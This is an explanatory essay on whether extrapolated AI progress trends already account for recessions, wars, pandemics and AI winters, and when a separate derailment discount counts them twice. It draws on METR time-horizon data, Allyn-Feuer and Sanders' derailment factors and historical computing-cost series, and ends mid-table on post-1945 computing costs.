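# Do AI trend forecasts already account for recessions, wars, pandemics and AI winters?

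## What does it mean to say that a trend already includes interruptions?

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by extending its past growth rate into the future. Many forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence use this method. The forecaster takes something that has grown steadily, such as the amount of computation used to train AI models, and works out when it will reach an important level. That level might be a system able to do a month of a software engineer's work, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level.

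Wars, recessions, pandemics or a collapse in AI funding could interrupt that growth, and forecasters disagree about how to account for this. Some start with the date or probability that the trend implies, then move the date later or lower the probability. Others reply that the trend covers past periods when such events happened, so its growth rate already reflects them and the adjustment counts them twice. The first group answers that recent AI trends are too short, and come from too calm a period, to reflect the worst that can happen. The disagreement is partly statistical and partly historical, and "the trend already includes that" can mean several different things.

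### How a trend forecast works

The textbook procedure is to find the line or curve that best fits the past data and extend it forward. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) notes that success depends on choosing a suitable curve. For AI, forecasters usually choose a straight line on a logarithmic scale, because the quantities in question have multiplied from year to year. Anything that doubles at regular intervals makes a straight line on such a scale, and the slope of the line is the growth rate. To forecast a date, the forecaster also needs a threshold, the level at which they will say that the thing has arrived.

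A much-used example comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of about 170 software and research tasks, which ran from a second or so to many hours, and then gave the same tasks to AI models released between 2019 and 2025. From the results they calculated each model's time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. For o3, from 2025, it was 110 minutes. They then fitted the line

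$$\log(\text{time horizon}) = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{release date}$$

and found that the time horizon had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Their threshold was 167 hours, about one month of human work.

Going from 110 minutes to 167 hours is a factor of about 91, or six and a half doublings. At 207 days per doubling, that takes 3.7 years. Counting from o3's release in April 2025, the threshold falls around the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues give a somewhat later central estimate, mid-2029, because they extend the fitted line and o3 sits above it.

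This calculation has no separate term for wars or recessions. The slope β summarizes everything that happened to the series between 2019 and 2025, good and bad, and extending it assumes more of the same. Sarma and colleagues list this as a limitation, writing that the method "assumes continuity" and cannot predict a plateau or a breakthrough. Kwa and colleagues say that their chart of the uncertainty around the 167-hour date leaves out future changes in the trend and whether the results carry over to real work, and that these two omissions account for most of their uncertainty. But the possible changes they name in their main text all come from within AI development: training models to act as agents, limits on the growth of compute, and AI taking over AI research.

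The estimation window is the span of past years from which the analyst calculates the growth rate. The choice of window affects both the rate and which interruptions the trend includes. In "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026), METR gave a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole series since 2019 and 89 days for the part since 2024. Someone who extends the line from 2019 can at least say that it ran through the COVID-19 pandemic, but someone who uses the faster line from 2024 can't.

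### Three kinds of series

It also matters which quantity the forecaster extends, since an event can hit one series hard and barely touch another.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is an input to AI, and it has the longest record of the series that forecasters commonly use. Sarma and colleagues put its growth for leading models at roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, about the start of the deep-learning era, when the compute behind notable models began to grow much faster than before. (Language models drafted most of the text of their report, which RAND, a policy research organisation, published after its staff had checked it. For the growth figure it cites Epoch AI, a group that tracks such data.)

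Benchmark results measure output, meaning how well models do on standard tests. Scores on most of these tests can't pass 100%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the best models went from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024, which leaves almost no room to extrapolate. Time horizons are also benchmark results, but they have no such ceiling, which probably explains much of their appeal to forecasters.

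Investment measures the money that companies put into AI, above all into chips and data centres. It is the most indirect of the three measures because it reflects what companies expect as much as what AI can do. Some forecasters extend revenue instead. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) includes a simple version, which starts with the leading AI companies' revenue of around $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031. The paper acknowledges that there is "something silly" about the exercise, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, but it still gives the result some weight.

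A recession would presumably reduce investment first, then compute, as planned data centres went unbuilt, and capabilities last. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the effect of compute on capabilities and concludes that the growth of time horizons is proportional to the growth of compute, so halving one would halve the other. That result depends on a contestable assumption, which the paper flags, that AI systems do not start to speed up AI research without extra compute. But if the result is even roughly right, a steady benchmark trend is weak evidence that a shock did no harm, because the effect may not have reached capabilities yet.

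### The discount, and the charge of double counting

A derailment discount is a separate adjustment that lowers a forecast's probability or delays its date to allow for events that interrupt progress. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) applies several, with one factor each for wars, pandemics and severe depressions.

Suppose a forecaster follows an index of AI capability that doubled eight times in the ten years from the start of 2016 to the end of 2025. Her threshold is another eight doublings away. At the same average pace, the index would reach it at the end of 2035, and she puts the chance of its doing so by then at 50%. She then estimates a one-in-five chance of a war or deep recession that would delay the threshold past 2035, so she multiplies 50% by 0.8 and publishes 40%. The reduction of ten percentage points is her derailment discount. She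 could instead have kept the probability at 50% and moved the date, say from 2035 to 2037.

Forecasters also lengthen their timelines for reasons unrelated to derailment. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, moved his median from the model's estimate of late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and training data might run short. The double-counting objection doesn't apply to this adjustment, only to discounts for the kinds of events, such as recessions, that already occurred during the period the trend covers.

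The charge is strongest if the invented index doubled in eight of the ten years and stood still in the other two because of a recession. It then grows by one doubling in an undisturbed year, so without any recession it would reach the threshold in eight years, at the end of 2033. The forecaster's line reaches it in 2035. By using the average growth rate, she has already allowed two years for recessions without noticing. When she then adds two more years for recessions and publishes 2037, she has allowed for four lost years, although the record shows only two. This is double counting, which means subtracting for a kind of interruption whose average effect has already lowered the fitted growth rate.

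People who raise this objection also point out that a fitted growth rate includes the period's good luck, such as unexpected research breakthroughs and sudden increases in funding. A forecaster who lists only future bad surprises, and subtracts each from a rate that averages over both kinds, will predict dates that are too late even if every item on her list is reasonable. If she wants to treat recessions separately, she should start from the undisturbed rate of one doubling a year and subtract their effect once.

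One can accept all of this and still reply that an average reflects only the events that happened in the period it covers, as often as they happened. Two flat years during a recession give a forecaster some evidence about recessions but none about a war between great powers. Such a war would be a rare large shock, meaning an event that one would expect less than about once in fifty years and that could halt AI progress for years. A window of six or even sixteen years will usually not contain one. The fitted growth rate then doesn't account for such shocks, so discounting the forecast for them doesn't count them twice.

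The choice of window makes this worse. Analysts start the compute trend around 2010 because fast growth began then, so the average excludes whatever held AI back before that. *The Validation Crisis*, an essay by someone who came to AI forecasting from quantitative finance, compares the major timeline forecasts to the author's own failed trading models because both fit a curve to one window, extend it, and read off the error bars "as though the future were simply more of the past". This is a fair warning about false precision, but on its own it only supports wider error bars in both directions. Supporting later dates requires a further argument about rare disasters.

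The two positions are compatible. The forecaster may be double counting when she subtracts for ordinary recessions but right to subtract for a great-power war. She can't defend a single reduction for "wars, recessions and so on" without saying how much of their effect the trend already includes.

### Three questions in one

The claim that a trend already includes interruptions conflates three questions: whether such events occurred during the period used to estimate the trend, whether they slowed the series, and whether future events will be similar to past ones in frequency and severity. People on both sides tend to answer only the first question but argue as if they had answered all three.

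The second question causes the most confusion. Suppose a pandemic fell inside the window and the series kept growing at its usual pace. Under the definition above, a separate discount for pandemics would not be double counting. The pandemic didn't lower the fitted growth rate, so the forecast contains no allowance for pandemics that the discount could duplicate. The sceptic still has a good objection to the discount. Judging by the record, a pandemic of that severity probably slows the series very little. This objection covers fewer cases than a charge of double counting would, because it applies to pandemics about as bad as the one on record and is much weaker for one ten times worse.

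| Did it occur in the window? | Did it slow the series? | What a separate discount amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Double counting, so far as future events are no more frequent or severe than past ones |
| Yes | No | A first count, but the record suggests that events of that size do little harm |
| No | Unknown | A first count, whose size has to come from evidence outside the series |

The third question can change the answer in every row, because a future shock would hit a much larger industry. Sarma and colleagues report that Cyc, a knowledge base that was the largest single project of the 1980s AI boom, received roughly $500 million over a decade. They put big technology firms' spending on AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion a year. It is unclear whether an industry of that size would withstand a recession better or worse than a small one, but there is no reason to assume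 it would respond in the same way.

### Shocks from outside and setbacks from within

Wars, pandemics and ordinary recessions are outside shocks, which would happen whether or not AI was advancing. Other interruptions, such as AI winters and safety pauses, start with AI's own results. An AI winter is a period of sharply reduced funding and interest in AI. Historians usually date the two main ones to the mid-1970s and to the late 1980s and early 1990s. A safety pause is a halt that developers or governments impose because a system looks dangerous.

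Forecasters have more evidence about outside shocks than about AI winters or safety pauses. Records of wars and financial crises go back centuries, so a forecaster needs the AI data only to judge how much damage each would do to the trend. For AI winters she has two main cases, both from when the field was tiny by present standards. She has even less evidence about safety pauses.

Setbacks that arise within AI also depend on the trend itself. Funders lose patience when results fall short of what researchers promised, so an AI winter is most likely in a future where the trend has already begun to fail. A forecaster who allows for the chance that progress stalls and then subtracts more for an AI winter may therefore be counting the same event twice, even if the estimation window contained no winter. Safety pauses, by contrast, become more likely as systems grow more capable, so an estimation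 window full of weaker systems will tend to understate their likelihood, and the faster the trend, the larger the understatement.

AI investment is especially exposed to setbacks within the field. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms that spend the most on AI are often the ones that make the boldest claims about how soon it will transform the economy, so their spending is not independent confirmation of those claims. A few disappointing years could therefore lead firms to cut their spending and temper their claims at the same time.

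Some interruptions are not clearly inside or outside AI. If disappointment with AI set off a stock-market crash that became a general recession, the cause would lie inside AI, but the damage would look like that of any other recession. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect war to become more likely as AGI comes within reach, because states that fear falling behind may attack. Such a war would not be an outside shock in the sense used here, and the historical frequency of wars would not be a reliable guide to its probability.

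## When does a separate discount count the same interruption twice?

If a series gains one unit a year for 16 years, except for one year when a recession stops all growth, it rises 15 units. A forecast that extends this average pace, about 0.94 units a year, allows 16 years for the next 15 units. Without a recession they would take 15 years, so the forecast already includes one stalled year.

The general rule is short. Let $g$ be growth in an undisturbed year, $p$ the chance of an interruption in any given year, and $c$ the growth that an interruption costs. Average growth is then

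$$\mu = g - pc$$

In the example, $g$ is 1, $p$ is 1/16, $c$ is 1, and $\mu$ is 15/16. A forecaster who starts from $\mu$ has already subtracted $pc$. If she expects interruptions to become more frequent or more severe, she should subtract only the increase in $pc$.

### How a fitted line weights a stalled year

Most forecasters don't divide the total gain by the number of years. They fit a line by least squares, which means choosing the line that makes the squared vertical distances to the data points add up to as little as possible. The slope of that line is also an average of the yearly gains, but a weighted one. With 17 annual data points, and so 16 yearly gains, the gain in year $k$ has the weight

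$$w_k = \frac{k(17-k)}{816}$$

The 16 weights add up to one, and they are largest in the middle of the window and smallest at its ends. A stall in the middle leaves the whole second half of the data one unit too low relative to the first half, which lowers the slope of the fitted line. A stall in the final year leaves only the last point too low, so it changes the slope less.

Since the stalled year contributes nothing instead of one unit, the slope falls by exactly that year's weight:

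| Method, and when the stall happened | Reduction in the growth rate | Years until the series gains 15 more units |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end average, stall in any year | 6.25% | 16.0 |
| Least squares, stall in the first year | 2.0% | 15.4 |
| Least squares, stall in the eighth year | 8.8% | 16.7 |
| Least squares, stall in the final year | 2.0% | 14.5 |

(The least-squares dates come from extending the fitted line itself, which doesn't pass exactly through the last data point.)

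So two people can fit the same kind of line to equally long records with one recession each, and one trend can already include much more of its recession than the other, depending on when the recession happened. A stall between the fourth and the thirteenth year lowers the slope by more than its proportional share. A stall in the first three or last three years lowers it by less, so a forecaster who makes a separate allowance for a very recent shock is mostly not double counting. METR fits its time-horizon line to models with irregular release dates rather than yearly data, so the weight of each period depends on the spacing of the releases, but events near the middle still affect the slope most.

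### Whether lost ground comes back

In the bottom row of the table, where the recession hits in the final year, the extended line gains its 15 units in 14.5 years, which is less time than the series would take even with no further recession. This happens because the fitted line ends about 0.8 units above the last data point. Anyone who reads a date off the line is predicting, perhaps without meaning to, that the series will jump most of the way back to where it would have been without the recession.

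That prediction is reasonable under one of the two standard models but not the other. Farmer and Lafond (2015) set out both models in *How predictable is technological progress?* and compared them on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to solar panels. In both models, $y_t$ is the logarithm of the measured quantity in year $t$, and $\mu$ is its trend growth per year.

In a trend-stationary series, each year's value is the trend line plus some noise:

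$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + e_t$$

The noise $e_t$ is independent from year to year. A recession pushes the series below the line, but the next year's value starts from the line again.

In a random walk with drift, each year's growth starts from wherever the series ended up the year before:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Writing this out from the first year gives

$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + \sum_{i=1}^{t} n_i$$

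Every past shock $n_i$ stays in the sum at full size. A series that loses a year's growth to a recession therefore stays a year behind unless a later positive shock makes up the difference.

The effect of a future recession on a forecast depends on which of these models is used. Suppose a series is forecast to cross a threshold in 16 years, and a recession comes in year five. If the series is trend-stationary, the crossing date hardly moves, because the series has eleven years to return to its line. A recession in year 16 would delay the crossing, since the series would be below its line just when it was due to cross. If the series is a random walk with drift, a recession of a given size causes the same delay whichever of the 16 years it comes in.

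A separate discount counts past interruptions twice only if they lowered the growth rate. In a trend-stationary series, which returns to its trend after an interruption, they didn't, apart from some distortion when one falls near the end of the window. The double-counting charge therefore applies to series that don't recover. A forecaster who adds two years for recessions to a trend-stationary series is still making a mistake, but the mistake is ignoring the recovery, and she would be wrong to do so even if she had never fitted a trend.

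For those series the estimate of growth is very simple. Farmer and Lafond average the yearly changes, and in that average all the intermediate values cancel:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{y_T - y_0}{T}$$

Only the first and last values remain, so this is the end-to-end average from the top row of the table. A forecaster who uses it starts from the latest data point and gets 16 years, no matter when the recession happened. But the growth rate then depends on just two data points, so a fluke or measurement error in either one will distort it.

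Which model is closer to the truth? Most of the cost series have only 15 or 20 data points, too few for unit-root tests, the standard statistical check on whether shocks are permanent. Farmer and Lafond therefore compared forecasts, and found that the random walk gave more accurate ones on average, especially for the next few years. They also found signs that setbacks tend to get worse before they stop. To capture this they let part of each shock, a fraction $\theta$, carry over into the following year:

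$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

A shock of size $v$ then permanently sets the series back by $v$ in its first year and by another $\theta v$ in its second. The value of $\theta$ that best matched the forecast errors was 0.63, so an initial setback of one unit grows to about 1.6. That estimate is shaky, because averaging the estimates for individual technologies gave only about 0.25, and some of the carry-over may be an artefact of using yearly averages. Still, both estimates are positive, so neither suggests that technologies usually catch up.

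None of the 53 series measures AI progress, though, and the answer may differ between AI's inputs and outputs. A company that postpones a data centre during a recession can build it afterwards, so training compute could plausibly catch up in part. It seems harder for the field to make up two years of research that nobody did. The random walk is probably the safer default, and double counting does the most harm under that model.

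The same cost data offer a rough test of whether a fitted growth rate already includes the average interruption. Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from past dates, looking up to 20 years ahead. They estimated each technology's rate from the six most recent years of data and made no separate allowance for wars or recessions. If these rates left out the usual effect of interruptions, actual progress should have repeatedly fallen short of the forecasts. They found no statistically detectable bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Further ahead, progress was slightly slower than forecast, but there was much less data. This supports extending a fitted rate without a general discount, but only modestly, because they had kept only technologies with a clear record of improvement.

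### The chance of missing a deadline

The discussion so far has been about when the series will most likely reach a given level. Many AI forecasts instead give the probability that it will do so by a certain year, which can't be calculated from a growth rate alone.

Suppose the series that needs 15 more units has a deadline 16 years away. If recessions stall it exactly once every 16 years, it is certain to meet the deadline. If each year instead has an independent 1-in-16 chance of a stall, the expected number of stalls is still one, but there is a 26% chance of two or more, and then the series misses the deadline. Average growth is 15/16 of a unit a year in both cases. That rate includes the full average effect of recessions, but a forecaster who knows nothing else can't tell whether the chance of missing the deadline is zero or about one in four.

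Whether a separate discount counts recessions twice depends on how the forecaster uses the date at which her trend line crosses the threshold. If she says the series will almost certainly have reached the threshold by then, she has left out the risk of an unusually bad run, and a colleague who lowers her figure to allow for recessions is correcting her. If she instead treats the date as the middle of a range and gives a 50% chance of reaching the threshold by then, the 50% already includes the average effect of recessions, and multiplying it by 0.8 for recessions counts them twice.

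The chance of missing a deadline depends heavily on how much slack there is. If the deadline is 18 years away instead of 16, the series can stall three times and still meet it, and the chance of missing it drops from 26% to about 2%, even though recessions are as frequent and cause as much delay as before. A discount calculated for one deadline is therefore of very little use for another.

A forecaster can also count an interruption twice when she sets the range of outcomes around her central date. One good way to set that range is to measure how wrong similar forecasts have been. Farmer and Lafond do this for technology costs, and their ranges widen the further ahead they forecast. Their data include several abrupt changes in trend, so the resulting errors are already reflected in the ranges. If a forecaster borrows a range like this and then widens it for "unexpected disruptions", she is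 partly counting those disruptions twice. She has good reason to widen a range that was drawn by assuming nothing would go wrong.

### Five derailment factors

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, whose 2023 paper puts the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, make an unusually good test case because they publish every number. By transformative AGI they mean AI that can do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour. They first estimate five technical steps, each on the condition that the earlier ones succeed:

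- researchers find the necessary algorithms (60%)
- AGI systems can learn faster than humans (40%)
- running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human (16%)
- companies build cheap and capable robots in quantity (60%)
- the production of chips and electricity grows massively (46%)

These multiply to about 1.1%. The next five factors are the chances of avoiding derailment: 0.70 for regulation, 0.90 for delays that AI itself causes, 0.70 for war, 0.90 for pandemics and 0.95 for severe depressions.

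$$0.011 \times (0.70 \times 0.90 \times 0.70 \times 0.90 \times 0.95) \approx 0.011 \times 0.38 \approx 0.004$$

War, pandemics and depressions have a combined factor of 0.60, so together they reduce a forecast by about 40%. The effect is easy to overlook in this paper because it only lowers the estimate from about 0.7% to the final 0.4%, and few readers would act differently on those two numbers. The same three factors would lower a 50% forecast to 30%.

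Each factor is the chance that a type of disruption doesn't delay AGI past 2043, not the chance that the disruption doesn't happen. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the risk of a depression at about 0.5% a year, or roughly 10% over twenty years, but reduce their forecast by only 5%. This assumes that half of such depressions would delay AGI past 2043. They give a 40% chance that a severe war breaks out by 2042 and a 30% chance that war derails AGI development. Sanders later stressed that they had tried to count only the most severe events, and that they thought most wars, pandemics and depressions would not delay AGI past the deadline.

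Double counting could arise within the list if one hazard causes another. A commenter on the paper pointed out that the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War were links in one causal chain, and doubted that wars and depressions can be treated as separate hazards. Sanders thought the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century looked fairly independent, and said that he and Allyn-Feuer had estimated each assuming the others don't happen. If they did so correctly, multiplying the factors is right, because the war factor covers any depression that a war sets off and the depression factor covers only the rest. If they made a mistake, the error is limited, since the combined factor would be 0.70 instead of 0.60 even if every derailing pandemic and depression coincided with a derailing war.

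### The objections, and Sanders's answer

Several readers objected when Allyn-Feuer and Sanders posted the paper online for discussion. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, said he couldn't tell what the derailment factors were factors of. Wars and pandemics seemed to him to affect the five technical estimates. For a separate discount to make sense, those estimates would have to mean something like the chance of AGI if nothing weird happens, but "weird stuff is guaranteed to be happening in the world". He ended up reading the 0.70 for war as the amount by which thinking explicitly about war lowers the forecast. On that reading, war is one more reason to expect longer timelines, and he thought the list should also include reasons to expect shorter ones.

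Sanders agreed with this reading. He said he and his co-author found it easier to forecast such things separately than to blend them invisibly into fewer factors. That is a fair defence of the format, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the factors listed all move the forecast in the same direction.

Christiano accepted that upheavals slow technology more often than they speed it up, but he also thought they tend to raise very small probabilities, because they add uncertainty. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2043 has a central estimate much later than that. AGI could arrive by 2043 only if events departed from her expectations, and great upheavals are one way that could happen.

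Erich Grunewald, another commenter, made the complaint about direction more specific. An event's potential to lower the chance of transformative AGI gets its own factor, while its potential to raise that chance is included only implicitly in the technical steps, if at all. His example was a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. When Sanders asked how likely such a war was to raise the chance of transformative AGI by 2043, Grunewald said maybe 20%, and more if it started by 2030. He also doubted the factor for depressions. He expected severe depressions to be much rarer than in the historical record if the world was on course for transformative AGI, because it would already have very useful AI by the 2030s. He had seen little trace of past financial crises in AI data, so he guessed that perhaps one in ten severe depressions would seriously derail progress, compared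 with the one in two that the paper's figures imply. Combined with the paper's 10% chance of a depression, his guess would make the factor 0.99.

AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the order of events the paper assumes. By the paper's numbers, the five technical steps have about a 1% chance of being complete by 2043. If they do succeed, they will most likely succeed just before the deadline, leaving almost no time afterward for a war to derail anything. The derailment factors make sense only if the war can come earlier and stop steps that would otherwise have succeeded. But in that case, Ngo argued, the paper shouldn't assume that AGI already exists when it estimates the risks, as it does when it discusses engineered pandemics.

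Sanders replied that they did mean interruptions that come before success. He said they first estimate the probability of "developing TAGI, assuming no derailments", and then the probability of derailment in a world that is otherwise on track. On engineered pandemics, he expected expensive or uneven AGI to arrive well before the cheap, transformative kind, so a world could have dangerous AI before it meets the paper's threshold. He conceded that they might have set the odds for Taiwan too high by picturing today's chip industry, because a world that had massively expanded chip production would depend less on the island.

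His answer rebuts the simplest version of the double-counting charge. If 1.1% is the probability in a world without derailments, it makes no allowance for war, so multiplying by 0.70 to account for war counts that risk only once. A reader can agree with Ngo that 0.70 is much too low without thinking that it counts any risk twice.

Ngo's other proposal changes the estimate more. A starting point in which nothing extreme happens leaves out extreme good luck as well as extreme bad luck, so a forecaster should put both back. He suggested three events that might "rerail" a world otherwise headed to miss the deadline: an international race to build AGI, an expensive superintelligent system that makes the missing scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that greatly increases funding for the field. He gave each a 5% chance, which made the chance of at least one 14% and raised the total probability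 of meeting the deadline from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, the total would be around 3%. Sanders called it "very reasonable" to include such scenarios and agreed that doing so gives much higher numbers.

The 14% should not be taken at face value. Ngo himself gave the main reason, which is that on the paper's assumptions most worlds that miss 2043 miss it by decades, so good luck would have to speed up progress by far more than bad luck would have to delay it. The jump is also this large only when the starting estimate is very low, because almost all the probability then lies in worlds that are off track and could be rescued. Starting from 50%, the five derailment factors alone give 19%, and adding Ngo's 14% chance of rescue raises that to 26%. This is a much smaller proportional increase, but it would still matter to someone planning around the forecast.

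### Finding out what the baseline assumes

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders can apply a war factor without double counting because of where they start. Applying the same factor to a date read off a fitted line may well count some interruptions twice. One way to check whether a forecast already allows for interruptions is to ask the forecaster how her estimate would change if she learned for certain that no war, recession or pandemic would happen before the deadline. If it would rise, it already includes an allowance, and the size of the rise shows how large the allowance is. If it would stay the same, she has assumed smooth progress and hasn't yet subtracted anything for interruptions.

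For the series with one stalled year in 16, the news would raise the growth rate from 15/16 to 1 and shorten the forecast from 16 years to 15. If we take Allyn-Feuer and Sanders at their word, it would not change the 1.1%.

It is hard to make an estimate that assumes no interruptions, because people seldom have evidence from a world without them. Christiano noticed that the 60% estimate for algorithms seemed to rest heavily on how often complicated projects go wrong. Sanders defended it by saying that much easier problems than AGI, such as self-driving cars, were taking longer than people had expected. Recessions and pandemics may have contributed to those delays. If they did, the 60% already includes a small allowance for them, even though it was meant to include none. The overlap is probably minor here, because Sanders mostly blames the difficulty of the task itself. It could be much larger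 for a step like expanding chip production, if the forecaster bases her estimate on the industry's past growth.

Many forecasts mix the two kinds of baseline. A forecaster might take the growth of training compute from a fitted trend, then use her judgment to estimate how much compute AGI will need and how soon better algorithms will reduce that amount. Her growth rate already reflects the interruptions that slowed the compute trend. Her estimates may not account for interruptions to research, since she could easily have imagined algorithms improving without any laboratories closing. A recession discount on the whole forecast would then count the effect on compute twice and the effect on research once. To avoid this, she would need to apply the discount to each part separately.

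Borrowing a discount from someone else's forecast is riskier still. Suppose a reader gives the mid-2029 date on METR's time-horizon line a probability of 50%, then multiplies by the 0.60 that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imply for war, pandemics and depressions. She may be double counting the pandemic, if COVID-19 slowed the line she is extending. She is also applying twenty years of risk to a forecast that covers about three. Spread evenly over the twenty years, the same risk would give a three-year factor of about 0.93. Sanders also told Christiano that their factors are so low partly because they estimated that transformative AGI, if it arrived at all, would arrive close to the 2043 deadline. He said that if AGI turns out to be easy and could come early, wars and depressions would be much less likely to delay it past 2043.

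## Did depressions, wars and AI winters slow computing and AI before 2010?

People who argue that technology trends already include large shocks often point to a chart of computing power that spans the twentieth century. The best-known version comes from *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist. He plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 famous calculators and computers. By his reckoning, this number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Growth continued through five technologies, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

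In *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson used the chart to argue that neither the two world wars nor any economic slump, including the Great Depression, had made a "meaningful change in the long-term trajectory". Moore's law is the observation by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, but Jurvetson uses the name for the whole century of progress. He was blunter in a talk the same year, available as Stanford eCorner's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2009), where he saw "absolutely no coupling to the economy". He accepted that the revenue and profits of the companies behind the machines swing wildly.

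Kurzweil made a similar claim about the economy. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to one of his books, he wrote that after each recession, including the Depression, the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been anyway. That amounts to saying that national income is trend-stationary. Even if he is right, the cost of computing need not behave the same way.

### How much data covers the Depression?

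If Kurzweil's 49 machines were spread evenly across the century, about eight of them would date from 1929 to 1945. The real number is probably smaller, since people built far more computers after the war than before it. *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century* lists his sources for a later version of the chart, which are mostly online chronologies of computer history.

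The economist William Nordhaus studied the early machines more carefully. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he assembled prices and speeds for 253 devices and compared them all with a person calculating by hand. He found 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the data reasonably reliable for only 12. Those 12 span some ninety years, so only a few can date from the Depression.

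A five-year standstill would be hard to see in data like these. At Kurzweil's pace for the period, it would leave computing about three times as expensive as it would otherwise have been. Nordhaus reports that estimates of an early machine's performance differ by as much as a factor of three, so the effect would be about as large as the measurement error on a single machine. The cost of computing also fell by a factor of about seven trillion between the age of manual calculation and 2006, and on a logarithmic chart of that whole fall, a factor of three takes up only 4% of the height.

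The choice of machines also makes interruptions hard to see. Jurvetson describes the dots as the price-performance leaders of their day, so the chart can't show a decline, because it leaves out any machine that is worse than its predecessors. If the Depression had stopped all progress for five years, the only sign would be a wider gap between two dots, in a part of the chart where the gaps are wide anyway.

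People who have charted this period disagree about how fast computing improved. Kurzweil's doubling every three years would multiply performance per dollar about ten-thousandfold between 1910 and 1950. Moravec (1998) plotted 150 computers in a figure from his book *Robot* and put the gain over manual methods between 1900 and 1940 at a thousandfold. Nordhaus thinks the whole advance from a skilled clerk to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s was perhaps tenfold.

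The gap is widest in the years that matter most here. In his 2005 appendix Kurzweil fitted this equation to his data, where $S$ is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

$$S = 10^{\,6.00\,\times\,(20.40/6.00)^{(\text{year}-1900)/100}\;-\;11.00}$$

According to the equation, computing power per dollar rose about fiftyfold between 1929 and 1944. Nordhaus estimates that progress before the war was around 3% a year, which gives a factor of 1.6 over the same 15 years. The equation describes a smooth curve, so it would have no dip in the 1930s even if progress had slowed then.

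Nordhaus also ran a regression on the cost of computing, with a separate trend for each decade after 1945. He estimated that the cost fell by only 0.6% a year before 1945, with a standard error of 1.0, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. If he is right, there was hardly a trend for the Depression to disturb, so it makes little sense to say that the trend continued through it undisturbed.

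His figures do contain one sign of resilience during a war. Manufacturers made about 120,000 calculating machines in the first decade of the century and 780,000 in the second, which included the First World War. But this series measures production, which can grow quickly while the machines barely improve, and it stops in 1920.

### The Second World War

Jurvetson's claim fits the Second World War even less well, because on Nordhaus's figures the war coincided with a lasting acceleration in computing, the largest change in the trend at any time. Nordhaus tested for the year in which the trend broke and found that 1944 was the most likely, although the data can't separate it from neighbouring years. After 1945 performance per dollar improved by an average of about 45% a year in the logarithmic growth rates he uses throughout, or about 57% a year in ordinary terms.

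It is less clear how much of the acceleration the war caused. Relays, vacuum tubes and the idea of a stored program all came into use within a few years of each other, and someone would probably have combined them in peacetime. But governments paid for several of the first machines because they were at war. The US Army commissioned ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, to calculate the paths of artillery shells, and British codebreakers built machines to attack German ciphers. The war is at least a possible example of what Richard Ngo called rerailing, in which an upheaval moves a technology forward.

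Another reading of the same history leaves Jurvetson's claim intact. If computing had been accelerating smoothly all century, as Kurzweil believes, then the war just happened to fall where the curve was getting steep. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared the two readings in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), using six long data series on storage, bandwidth and computing speed, including the costs of each. Five of the six reach back into the nineteenth century. A constant growth rate failed in all six. A curve with one sudden break scored slightly better than a smoothly accelerating one in five of them, but the differences were much too small to decide between the two readings.

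We can't tell from the data whether the war permanently raised the growth rate or made no difference to it. Neither possibility means that the war slowed computing, so this record gives forecasters no reason to lower their forecasts to account for wars. But the United States did most of the early work on electronic computers, and its factories came through the war intact. This one case therefore tells us little about a war that destroys the places where computers are made.

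Nagy and colleagues also found that departures from the trend weren't independent from one observation to the next, so a series that was behind tended to stay behind for a while. They assumed in their model that these departures eventually fade and didn't compare it with a random walk, so even these long series don't show whether computing catches up after a setback.

### Computing after 1945

From 1945 on, there are enough machines to look at each decade separately. The table below shows the rates from Nordhaus's regression, the halving times they imply, and the main shocks in each period.

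| Period | Fall in the cost of computing, % a year (logarithmic) | Time for the cost to halve | Shocks in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | over a century | Great Depression, two world wars |
| 1945–55 | 45.1 | 1.5 years | Korean War, two US recessions |
| 1955–65 | 42.5 | 1.6 years | two US recessions |
| 1965–75 | 36.3 | 1.9 years | oil shock, two US recessions, start of the first AI winter |
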